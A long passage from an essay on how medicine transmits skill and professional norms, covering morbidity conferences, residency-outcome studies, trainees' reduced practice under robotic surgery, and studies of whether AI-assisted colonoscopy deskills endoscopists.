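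Over the following week Chen dreamed that she had loosened the patient's restraints, so vividly that she no longer knew whether she had. At the conference she stressed the 45 minutes she had spent trying to revive him, because she expected the audience to hold her accountable for his death. The chief questioned her and finally asked how she explained the death. Before she could answer, he said he had spoken to the nurses and doctors involved. He blamed the temporary intensive care unit, where nobody could have properly monitored the corner room. Another attending recalled a patient of her own who had been poorly monitored there, and people slapped Chen on the back as they left.

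Bosk regarded these conferences as both a lesson and a ritual that bound very independent people to a group and its standards. Chen's experience supports this, though the standards she met were mixed. The chief found out what had happened before he judged anyone, and he named a fault that the hospital could fix. Chen writes that the conferences more often end with the attending held responsible, so residents regularly see a senior take the blame. But the senior resident had treated the death as something awkward to explain, and Chen chose what to emphasize with blame in mind. Presenters also customarily speak as flatly as possible and in the passive voice, which lets them describe a mistake without mentioning who made it. Despite the ritual, Chen did not talk about the death with her fellow residents or her family.

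Patients do not attend these conferences, so a resident can become used to admitting errors to colleagues without ever having told a patient about one. A good example seems to matter in learning to do that. In *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care*, an interview study, a junior doctor describes making an error in a patient's treatment and not knowing how to tell the patient. An older colleague offered to do it. The junior stood in the corner, feeling like a naughty schoolboy, while the colleague told the patient plainly that someone had made a mistake and that they were sorry. The junior said he learned a lot from it. Such moments were rare, and most of the juniors said errors came up only in informal places such as their own office.

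*Learning Through Experience* comes closer to measuring conduct. It scored 49 residents on how well they disclosed an error. Average scores ranged from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5 across specialties, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the residents did better than an earlier group of 42 in internal medicine. In interviews they credited workshops and formal conferences, as well as watching seniors and talking cases over with them. Apprenticeship had existed all along, so the improvement over the earlier group is hard to attribute to it and may be evidence for formal teaching. The scores measure how well residents disclose an error while being assessed, so they don't show whether residents would disclose, unprompted, an error nobody else had noticed.

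### Complications by place of training

Researchers cannot easily observe thousands of doctors at such moments, but they can look at what happens to the doctors' patients. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) summarizes the best-known attempt. Asch and colleagues studied all 4.9 million hospital deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who performed them had trained in 107 residency programs, 43% of the accredited programs in the country. The researchers ranked the programs by how often mothers treated by their graduates had major complications, such as lacerations, hemorrhage and infection.

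After adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors, 10.3% of women had a major complication if their obstetrician trained in a program in the best fifth, compared with 13.6% for the worst fifth, a difference of about one woman in 30. Luck is unlikely to explain all of this difference, because programs whose graduates had few complications of one kind also tended to have few of the others, in both vaginal and cesarean births. Some of it may still be luck, since ranking programs by complications and comparing the two ends would show a gap even if the programs were equally good.

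Discharge records make it hard to tell how much of this is skill and how much is norms. Bosk's surgeons sorted errors by cause, but a discharge record contains only the result. A woman may bleed heavily because the obstetrician's hands slipped, because the obstetrician chose the wrong treatment, or because nobody answered a call from the ward. Infections may be better evidence of conscientiousness than lacerations, since they depend partly on whether people follow dull routines when no one is looking, but the rankings combine the two. Many normative lapses also harm no one and leave no trace in the records. I read the 3.3-point gap mainly as evidence about skill and judgment, with diligence contributing an unknown amount.

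Of the 97 studies in *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, only the obstetric study connected where doctors had trained with the outcomes of their later patients. Later studies have also made this connection. Mathias (2015), in *Using patient outcomes to assess surgical residency program performance*, reports a study of general surgery in which patients had significantly fewer adverse events if their surgeon came from a program in the top third. *Current trend of accreditation within medical education* lists a Dutch study that found a correlation between obstetric training and complications, and American studies that connected residency with how conservatively doctors treat patients and how much they spend. The American studies come a little closer to norms, because leaving a patient alone when treatment would do no good takes both knowledge and some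 resistance to the wish to be seen doing something.

### Doctors on the same ward

Graduates of good programs may get jobs in good hospitals, and healthier or better-informed patients may seek them out. Asch's listed adjustments include the state and whether the hospital had its own residency, but not the particular hospital. Kissel and Roy (2025), in *The Role of Physician Training in Racial Disparities in Maternal Healthcare*, dealt with both problems. They used claims from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, for 2.86 million deliveries between 2015 and 2019 by 9,633 doctors from 272 programs. They left out planned deliveries, so each woman got whichever obstetrician was on shift when her labor began, and they compared doctors who worked in the same hospital in the same month. The women's health and background strongly predicted their complications but hardly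 predicted where their doctor had trained, as one would expect if patients were matched to doctors by chance.

Kissel and Roy compare residency programs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the ranking and call the effects of residency small. The programs differed by only about one percentage point in complications, which averaged 9.4%, and by 2.6 points in cesareans, which nearly a third of the first-time mothers had.

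The two studies' results are closer than they sound. If the programs' effects follow a bell curve, a one-point difference between those two programs implies a gap of about two points between the average of the best fifth and the average of the worst. Asch found 3.3 points, on a higher overall rate. Some of the two points will be noise, because a program needed only ten graduates to be included. Kissel and Roy checked for noise by shuffling the programs among the deliveries 500 times, and the real pattern differed from the shuffled ones. But shuffling deliveries also splits up each doctor's patients, so the check cannot separate a program's influence from ordinary differences between doctors. I suspect that training has a real but modest effect on complications, and that part of the gap in the earlier study came from where the graduates went to work.

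Kissel and Roy focused mainly on race, which brings their study closer to ethics than the others. Doctors are supposed to treat patients equally well, and several residencies advertise a diverse mix of patients as part of their training. Among the 68 programs whose graduates did best at avoiding complications in Black women, 26 were also among the best quarter for white women, but 10 were among the worst. Noise would somewhat weaken the link between results for the two groups, but it looks as though a program can produce doctors who are good with one group of patients and mediocre with another.

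They then asked whether doctors who had trained among more Black patients treated Black and white women more equally. They used a statistical model to predict, from each woman's medical condition, how likely doctors in general were to choose a cesarean, and counted a decision as out of line if fewer than a fifth of doctors would have made it. About 4.1% of white women received such a decision, and the rate for Black women in the same hospitals was 0.4 percentage points higher. Training in an area with a larger Black population made no measurable difference to that gap. This measure of training is crude because it describes the area around the hospital, not the patients a given resident treated. Still, if doing the work were enough to teach equal treatment, some effect should have appeared. Kissel and Roy suggest that contact may help only when people discuss it openly. An attending who never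 mentions race on rounds may teach residents very little about it, however many Black patients they see.

### Good already, or made good

The main alternative to the transmission argument in medicine is the selection effect. Top programs attract the most talented candidates, who might have become good doctors wherever they trained. Asch points out that patients have no reason to care which explanation is right. But it matters a great deal for the transmission argument, which holds that the training itself makes a difference.

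Asch and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using scores from medical licensing examinations, which doctors usually take around the start of residency. They had complete scores for 74% of the doctors, and adjusting for them left the ranking of programs largely unchanged. They offer two interpretations: the examinations may fail to capture clinical ability, or what doctors learn in residency may matter more than what they bring from medical school. The first seems hard to deny for norms, since a written examination does not measure whether someone will get up at night to answer the pager. A program that selects reliable people through interviews and teachers' letters would look the same in these data as one that takes whoever applies and makes them reliable.

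The shift-based comparison does not solve this problem either, as Kissel and Roy acknowledge. Patients get their doctors by chance, but doctors and residency programs choose each other. Someone who likes operating may pick a residency known for cesareans, and the obstetricians Kissel and Roy interviewed could name universities with that reputation. The ideal experiment would assign doctors to residencies at random. A more practical study would follow a program that suddenly changed its chief or its rules. Residents already in the program could not have chosen the change, so if those who trained under it for three years later behaved differently from those who did so for one, training would be the more likely cause.

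Doctors' records as students also offer some evidence on this question. If students who lie or neglect their duties are more likely to face a licensing board decades later, then some people bring bad conduct to residency, and residency fails to correct it. But we would still know little about everyone else, including students whose conduct was neither good nor bad enough to be recorded. Medical school is also partly an apprenticeship, so students may have learned their misconduct there.

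Practice clearly accounts for some of the skill that doctors acquire. Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013), in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, followed new obstetricians and found that their complication rates improved steadily with years of practice after residency. Norms may not improve in the same way. An obstetrician with poor technique sees the patient bleed and can learn from that without a supervisor, but a doctor who writes a false entry in the notes may never hear about it. If so, supervision matters more for honesty than for technique, and a hospital that kept the practice but had fewer senior doctors could produce doctors who are as skilled as before but keep less honest records.

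### What else residents pick up

The hidden curriculum of seniors' behavior can work against the official one. In *The "hidden curriculum" and residents' attitudes about medical error disclosure*, Martinez and Lehmann (2013) found that surgical residents were more likely than residents in other fields to report having seen a punitive response to an error, and less likely to feel comfortable discussing errors openly. These findings cover reports and attitudes, not conduct, but they suggest that the surgeons' distinction between forgivable and unforgivable mistakes does not always reach residents, who may notice only that someone was reprimanded.

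Quasi-normative rules probably add to the confusion. A first-year resident who is scolded as harshly for using the wrong thread as for failing to report a fever cannot easily tell which rule protects patients. The surgeon at the Association for Academic Surgery sees some good in these rules. Residents who learn several masters' methods can later combine the best of them, and an attending who spots the wrong suture knows that the resident was not paying attention. But the surgeon also noticed that many residents had come to see each procedure as having one right way, the attending's. Medical students practicing in a simulation laboratory, who had never had to please an attending, asked about all the other ways of doing it.

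According to *The Moment of Patient Safety*, British sociologists found that doctors in Britain forgave routine errors but also suppressed them, unless the errors were especially serious or kept happening. A trainee among such colleagues would learn to be understanding toward other doctors and to keep quiet about their errors in front of everyone else.

Bosk (2006) gives the clearest example of a bad norm. In *Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?*, he recalls an attending who publicly abused residents when they fell short of his standards. He writes that if he had shadowed only that surgeon, he might have thought the bullying was part of what made a surgeon excellent. But several of the surgeon's colleagues were equally skilled, got the same results and treated people with respect. A resident who trained mainly under one attending would not have been able to make that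 comparison.

Bosk traced part of this style to war. The attendings he watched in the 1970s had perfected their skills in army field hospitals in Korea, influenced by teachers who had learned theirs in the Second World War. Instant obedience may have served patients when an operation depended on one surgeon, but modern surgery needs several specialists who will speak up, and the habit had become harmful. In the case that prompted Bosk's article, a surgeon was shouting at the staff while placing a port for drugs in a seven-year-old boy with leukemia. An X-ray technician and an anesthesiologist both noticed that the guidewire seemed to have gone into the boy's heart. Neither said anything, because the surgeon was known for berating people who offered opinions. The boy began to bleed into the sac around his heart. He spent the night on a ventilator, needed another operation weeks later and got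 part of his chemotherapy late.

If Bosk is right about where the style came from, surgeons did pass this norm from one generation to the next through long supervised work. That supports the first step of the transmission argument, but it doesn't show that the profession would be worse off if such norms were no longer passed on. To change the style, Bosk wanted medical schools to teach teamwork early, surgeons to tell new stories in which the team is the hero, and hospital leaders to stop tolerating bullies, rather than leaving residents to absorb better habits.

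## Robotic surgery: trainees with less of the operation to do

The surgeons Bosk watched could judge whether a resident was conscientious because they needed the resident beside them. An open operation, in which surgeons cut the patient open and work by hand, usually takes four hands. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, a four-armed robot that US regulators approved in 2000, lets one surgeon do nearly all of an operation alone. Residents at hospitals that bought one kept their posts and their long hours but did much less of the operating, so their experience is the closest anyone has studied to novices losing their work to a technology.

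A surgical robot is not AI, since a surgeon moves every instrument from a console and almost nothing is automated. But like software that writes first drafts for a law partner, it lets an expert manage without a beginner's help. The change is milder for senior surgeons, who go on operating and keep their skill, whereas seniors who hand a task to AI may lose theirs too. It is harsher for residents, who cannot practice on a robot that the hospital is using, while a junior lawyer can use the same AI model as the partner.

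### The same morning with and without the robot

The management scholar Matthew Beane describes the old routine in *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators*. The resident helped the nurses and anesthesiologists position and sedate the patient, then often made the incision, sealed blood vessels and placed clamps to expose the organ. Around then the senior surgeon arrived and took charge. The resident suctioned blood and held tissue out of the way, and did more of the main task over the years. Afterward the senior surgeon left to do the paperwork and the resident closed the wound. Laparoscopic surgery, in which surgeons work through small slits with a camera and long tools, divided the work in much the same way.

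*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) illustrates the change with two prostate operations involving Kristen, a senior resident. In the first, an open operation, she wheels the patient in at 6:30 a.m. and leads the dissection while the attending works beside her. By 8:15 she has closed the wound, letting a junior resident who had been looking over her shoulder put in the last line of stitches. Six months later, in a robotic operation, the attending leads the attachment of the robot's arms to the patient and then sits down at a console 15 feet away. Kristen is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes out of four hours.

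For the rest of the time, a resident either stands at the bedside, suctioning smoke and fluid, or watches from a second console or a screen. Watching teaches less than it used to. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* describes how, in open surgery, the resident stands so close to the attending that their arms often tangle, and can see where the attending puts each finger. In robotic surgery, the resident sees the instruments move but not the attending's hands. If Polanyi was right that apprentices pick up what a master cannot put into words, this is a serious loss.

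Robotic surgery also changes how attendings correct residents. An attending who dislikes what the resident is doing can tap a touch screen and take back control in front of everyone. One resident told Beane that this felt like a child's punishment, complete with "a dunce cap". Residents corrected during open surgery keep working, whereas a resident who loses the controls doesn't get to fix the mistake.

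The attendings had a good reason to keep the controls. Beane saw an expert remove possibly cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and, on another day, a resident struggle for forty minutes with the same task. A longer operation keeps the patient under anesthesia longer, which adds risk. In open surgery, seniors could usually fulfill their duty to the patient and their duty to teach together, because the patient needed the resident's hands. With the robot, these duties conflicted, and attendings generally put the patient in the room ahead of the resident's future patients.

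### How much practice residents lost

Beane did the research for *Shadow Learning* (2018) as a doctoral student at MIT. For two years he compared robotic with open surgery at five hospitals. He has put the total at 94 operations lasting 478 hours, although elsewhere he speaks of hundreds of procedures. He then ran blinded interviews at 13 more top-tier teaching hospitals with senior surgeons and with residents those surgeons considered either average or high-performing.

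His best-known number comes from an earlier article, Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), where he estimated that the robot had cut the time residents spent operating by a factor of ten to twenty. Rough arithmetic makes this believable. Residents sometimes had only five or ten minutes at the controls, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. If a resident operates for most of an open case like Kristen's, which took 105 minutes, the ratio is between ten and twenty. Beane limited the estimate to his own sites and to the da Vinci, mostly in urology, the specialty with the most experience using it. Retellings tend to omit these limits. Masuda (2020), in *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning*, quotes him as saying only that residents "get ten to twenty times less practice".

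Since 2003, American rules have also capped residents' working week at 80 hours. This reduced their time in every kind of operation, so it cannot explain a difference between open and robotic surgery in the same hospitals. Beane thought at most one resident in five at top institutions was learning robotic surgery successfully, yet all the residents finished with the legal right to perform it.

The study measured practice and, less directly, skill, but not harm to patients. Beane cites a survey of 50 randomized trials in which patients did about as well after robotic surgery as after conventional or laparoscopic surgery. Those trials tested the robot, not the training, so experienced surgeons' good results could have offset worse results from poorly prepared new surgeons.

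### Three ways to learn regardless

The few trainees who did become competent used methods that Beane calls shadow learning because they went against the norms of surgical training and drew little attention.

The first practice Beane describes is premature specialization. Some residents began concentrating on robotics in medical school or earlier, looking for research projects and mentors who could get them near a robot, and neglected the rest of their training. Most were heading for jobs that required general skills. The gap in their training could also matter during a robotic operation. If the surgeon nicks a vein badly, the team has to pull the robot away, cut the patient open and fix the damage by hand, and Beane doubts that early specialists are ready for that.

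Others relied on abstract rehearsal with simulators and video, though the profession prized learning on real patients. One resident watched an hour-long recording of a single procedure about 200 times. Surgeons often published such recordings because the operation had gone well, so viewers rarely saw anyone recover from a mistake. The simulator software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to wait into the evening for an empty operating room. Most hospitals required only about four hours of simulator practice a year.

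In undersupervised struggle, residents operated on patients near the limit of their ability with little expert help, often in violation of hospital policy. Some worked under star surgeons who officially ran several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Urology residents rotated into departments where the attendings were less skilled with the robot than the people who had trained the residents. These attendings trusted the residents' elite background, sometimes asked their advice, and were less able to notice when the residents' work was poor. The residents told Beane that they were often nervous, but that the struggle was how they learned.

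### Breaking rules with permission

These practices broke rules of very different importance. Watching a video 200 times breaks only a custom about how surgeons should learn, and staying late to use the simulator seems more conscientious than improper. Residents who specialized early did more harm, because attendings gave more console time to those who could already operate well, leaving less for everyone else. Operating without proper supervision breaks a rule meant to protect patients. A resident who deliberately picks the attending least able to spot an error weakens that protection, even if the operation goes perfectly.

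According to *Shadow Learning*, nobody punished or forbade any of this. Beane (2018), in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, adds that nobody discussed it openly. This hidden curriculum was particularly awkward because the hospital's policy required supervision, the attendings knew or could have known that it was missing, and the residents who went without it became the most skilled. Bosk's surgeons forgave residents who tried honestly and failed, but condemned those who failed in a duty. Here, residents who failed in a duty could earn more time at the controls if they operated well.

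Beane explains this with the sociologist Robert Merton's argument that people turn to deviance when legitimate means no longer get them something they value. A residency that still expected competence but had stopped providing the practice would lead even residents of good character to break rules. On this view, the damage to norms comes from the gap between what a profession demands of its juniors and what it lets them do. A profession could close that gap by restoring the practice or by lowering its demands, though few patients would want it to lower them.

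In his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, Beane takes a more favorable view. He defines productive deviance as practices that challenge norms and policies but that people tolerate because they lead to better results in the work those norms govern. He traces surgeons' use of it to absorb new technology to the early 1800s, and suggests that it matters most in the first ten to twenty years of a major technical change. If so, surgeons have passed on the practice of bending rules, and a profession that strictly enforced every training norm might have been slower to adopt techniques that helped patients.

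It is hard to define a practice by its results because nobody knows them beforehand. Laparoscopic gallbladder removal first appeared in an academic journal in 1989, and by 1993 surgeons in Canada and the United States were doing at least 80% of gallbladder removals that way. The technique became the standard treatment, but the rush to adopt it raised complication rates, and some patients suffered severe organ damage or died. According to the American College of Surgeons (2023), some early users of the robot took a workshop of a day or two, tried a case and got a bad outcome. Surgeons can call rule-breaking productive after a technique succeeds, but the first patients were treated before anyone knew whether it would.

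Beane did not follow his residents into later practice, so his study cannot show whether shadow learners later hid errors or left their own residents alone with patients. They might be more careful than their peers, since people who give up their evenings to practice probably take the work seriously. The da Vinci now records who is at the controls and for how long, so a researcher could compare how surgeons from different training programs supervise their own juniors.

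### What patients agree to

Patients usually consent to an operation by a named surgeon, with a resident taking some part. *How Should Risk Be Communicated to Patients When Developing Resident Surgeon Robotic Skills?* (Bobel and Cleary, 2023) describes a fictional fourth-year resident whose attending unexpectedly gives her the console during a hernia repair and tells her to sew in the mesh. She has sewn in only part of such a mesh before and has not finished the recommended simulations. She accepts, and wonders what to tell the patient and the family.

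Bobel and Cleary say that attendings should explain the resident's role when they ask for consent, which surgeons have historically neglected to do. They think it impractical to divide every operation into segments and name a surgeon for each, because plans change during surgery. They defend Dr. A, the attending, who was present and knew Dr. B's work well. Simulation courses have yet to show any benefit to patients, they say, so the attending's judgment of the resident is the best safeguard available. They also cite evidence that patients do no worse when residents take part.

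This defense applies to Dr. B but not to undersupervised struggle, in which the attending was either out of the room or a poor judge of the resident's work. A patient who accepts a supervised resident has not agreed to either of those conditions. To get honest consent, an attending would have to tell the patient beforehand about an arrangement that the department did not discuss even internally.

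An app from Intuitive uses the robot's records to show which parts of an operation each surgeon performed. Bobel and Cleary want hospitals to treat these data like a morbidity and mortality conference, using them for teaching and keeping them out of court. Cleary has accepted speaking fees from Intuitive. Keeping the data private might well encourage surgeons to review their mistakes candidly, but patients would have to rely on the surgeon's account of who operated.

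### Whether residents are back at the controls

Residents have regained some access, mostly senior residents doing simpler operations. Green, Mahuron and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Robotic Technology Into Resident Training*, cite an earlier study in which 63% of general surgery residents had taken part in a robotic operation but only 18% had used the console. National records from gynecology look better. Ruhotina, Cai and Burns (2026), in *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents*, found that the average number of robotic cases logged as surgeon rose from 32.9 per graduate in 2018 to 47.4 in 2024. Over the same period, abdominal hysterectomies, which are open operations, fell from 40 per graduate to 26.2. Residents enter these cases themselves and decide what counts as being the surgeon, so the logs may include operations in which the attending did most of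 the work.

Console data avoid that problem. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) compared residents' own estimates with the robot's records for 66 operations at a community program in the first half of 2022. The median resident had done between 51% and 75% of the operation but thought it was between 26% and 50%. That is a reason to be cautious about interviews and surveys in which residents report how little they are allowed to do. But the operations all came from one program and from rooms with two consoles, and about half were hernia repairs. Senior residents did 58 of the 66 operations, and the juniors completed at most a quarter of theirs.

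Attendings still do most of the work in harder operations. In *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, senior trainees did 15% or 23% of the operation, depending on the measure, and juniors did very little. In urology, Beane's main specialty, *Models and Metrics for Medical Education in Urology* reports that 64% of chief residents said they could not remove part of a kidney with the robot on their own. Of the Dutch residents surveyed in *Exploring needs, prevalence and experience with robotic-assisted surgery training among residents*, 86% had never been the main surgeon at the console.

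A second console helps if attendings are willing to use it. At Beane's sites it made no notable difference. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* covers a more recent study in which gynecology fellows who trained with two consoles performed significantly more steps than those with one, without compromising patient safety. Many hospitals lack a second console. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, an Italian survey of trainees and young attendings, 46% of respondents had a double console at their center, and a third said that experienced surgeons did not offer adequate tutoring.

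Programs have also begun to write down what residents must do before they can operate. The Stanford Department of Surgery's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) lists the online modules, laboratory sessions, simulator work and bedside assistance that residents must complete before they sit at an active console. Its director of robotic education, Aaron Dawes, wanted the process to be "fair, transparent, and learner-driven". Such a process would remove much of the reason for residents to seek out an inattentive attending. Ireland's surgical college, RCSI, has gone further with a three-year national program that covers communication and teamwork as well as technique, described in *A New Era in Surgical Training*. Its robotic curriculum began only in September 2026.

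Residents sometimes practice on patients before they take these courses. In *Balancing the scales*, a study of 39 residents who took one program's robotic curriculum between 2019 and 2023, 85% had already used the console in the operating room. The manufacturer, rather than the profession, also sometimes sets the entry requirements. The center in *Impact of case-specific learning goal on robotic-assisted surgery care delivery* follows Intuitive's rules for residents, which require two online modules, a simulator score of at least 90% and five operations as bedside assistant. A manufacturer has good reason to want surgeons who can handle its machine, but less reason to care whether they call the attending when they get into difficulty.

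General surgery residents still have no required number of robotic operations. Trinity Health Michigan's *2025 Defined Category Averages* (2025) lists 2024–25 minimums of 100 basic and 75 complex laparoscopic cases, but no robotic minimum. Urology requires 80 robotic cases. A minimum would give programs a reason to let residents operate, but unless programs also checked the console records, residents could meet it with cases in which they did very little.

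## AI-assisted colonoscopy and the claim of moral deskilling in medicine

Surgical robots left residents with less of the operation to do. With the AI that some hospitals now use in colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel, the doctor still does the whole procedure and the software only helps with the looking. Even so, the best-known evidence that AI makes doctors worse comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, researchers reported that experienced Polish specialists found fewer precancerous growths when working without the software than they had before it arrived. The study included no trainees and did not measure moral judgment, yet medical writers often discuss it alongside never-skilling in trainees and moral deskilling, as though it supported those worries too.

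### What the software does and what doctors count

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth of any kind). The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it won't flag a polyp that stays out of view because the doctor skipped a fold or pulled back too fast.

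Hospitals judge this work by the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of a doctor's colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Finding five adenomas in one patient counts the same as finding one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. The rate also depends on the patients, since adenomas are more common in men and much more common after the age of 60, so comparing two periods is fair only if the patients were similar in both.

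Thorough inspection takes some conscience as well as a trained eye. A patient whose doctor hurried goes home reassured, and if a missed adenoma becomes a cancer years later, it is hard to trace the cancer to that colonoscopy. Like the night nurse's copied breathing rate, a careless colonoscopy can look the same on paper as a careful one. A falling detection rate could therefore reflect poorer skill or less care.

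### Polish specialists without the AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. The software then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each center's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

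Before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance would rarely produce a fall of six points, though the true figure could plausibly lie between about two and ten. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, so the doctors did no better with the software than they had before using it. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change, which suggests that the adenomas the doctors missed were less dangerous ones.

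A change in patients may explain some of the drop in detection. Poland suspended its national screening program on 1 January 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The doctors were not necessarily busier, since they had stopped screening, but they were probably seeing different people. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjustment for sex and for being over or under 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thought unmeasured differences between the patients probably remained, and found it unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly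 assigned to examinations without AI.

The 25.3% figure is consistent with two explanations. Using the software may have lowered the doctors' unaided detection rate by six percentage points, and switching it on may have recovered three of them. Or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the software may have helped a little.

Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, in which people with unusually good results tend to do less well next time. Budzyń and colleagues concede this for the two centers that started with the highest rates and fell the most. The doctors show a similar pattern. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. By rough arithmetic, the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, so the result depends heavily on a few people who had been doing very well.

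### Lost skill or less attention

Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors who get used to the software become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when it is off. They measured none of these, and the work they cite for this concerns AI and laziness in education. But a lapse of attention fits the timing better than a loss of skill. To answer the objection that the doctors' skills might have drifted for reasons unrelated to AI, they argue that such experienced people would be unlikely to change much within a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in that time.

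The Polish researchers also cite an earlier laboratory study, which found that doctors' eyes traveled less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software to draw a box around a polyp may keep waiting when the software is off. Bosk's surgeons would have treated a careless inspection as a failure of duty and a failure to recognize an adenoma as an error of skill. A lapse that happens because a doctor's gaze has narrowed without their noticing falls somewhere between the two. The best evidence of such narrowing would be how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, but the Polish researchers did not have those times.

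Doctors may also have shifted their effort to other useful parts of the procedure. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. With software checking each frame, a doctor might spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter does not show that the Polish doctors did this. It recommends that hospitals track results with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the software off, which would at least reveal a problem. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

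### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The main contrary result came in June 2026 from a team that included Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. These differences could be due to chance. The Norwegian estimate is consistent with a lasting decline of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, but not with one as large as the 31% in Poland.

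The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up entirely, so the effect could be real but fade once the software is gone, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian doctors counted polyps by estimated size, with no laboratory test, and ignored the smallest. A doctor who had stopped noticing tiny adenomas would therefore look worse by the Polish measure but unchanged by the Norwegian one.

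*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), a Japanese study, is more like the Polish one because AI remained in use throughout. It followed results from 2021 to 2023 at a center that installed the software in half its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. The study shows no sign of a drop like the one in Poland, though over three years ordinary experience could have hidden some harm from the software.

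*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, classes the Polish result as a "signal", its label for findings from single studies or from designs open to other explanations. That seems about right. The data on experts are real but conflicting, and suggest that any loss may be small, temporary or limited to certain ways of using the software. The benefit to patients is also uncertain. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomized trial has shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths.

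### Trainees who start with the software

Never-skilling needs a different test, in which researchers train some beginners with AI and others without it, then compare both groups with the software off. The closest evidence comes from the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the rates before and after AI use were practically the same.

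Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the AI neither taught these doctors anything lasting nor harmed them. But the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and doctors at that stage might have improved in that time anyway. Without a group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether the software held them back. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. None of the seven was a beginner, since taking part required at least 100 previous examinations. The Japanese study also left out examinations by novices.

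In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will look for the software's marks instead of for polyps and never learn to scan the colon as a good endoscopist does. They propose sessions with the AI off and studies that follow young doctors for years. The Polish researchers agree that the question matters for training and say that the evidence, including their own, is scarce.

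Optimists have more data, but most of it describes trainees while they are using the tool. A 2026 randomized trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found that AI helped junior endoscopists find more adenomas, though most of the extra ones were tiny. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, describe radiology residents who, when using AI, made fewer errors in scoring chest X-rays and agreed with one another more often. They call this upskilling, and argue that a trainee who has to confirm or overrule each suggestion learns a little each time. That could well be true, but a resident can also do well by copying the AI's good answers. An experiment on programmers did test what people had learned after working with AI. Despite their optimism, Oettl and colleagues argue that never-skilling is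 a greater long-term threat than deskilling, though they have no measurements to support this.

### What specialists fear

Doctors are nevertheless worried about deskilling. In May 2026, Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries who examine and treat the airways with instruments (*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, 2026). Of these, 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode doctors' procedural skills, and 83% that it would keep trainees from developing their own, but 87% thought AI had high clinical value. Only 38% had heard of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but 81% considered it clinically relevant after reading the questionnaire's definition.

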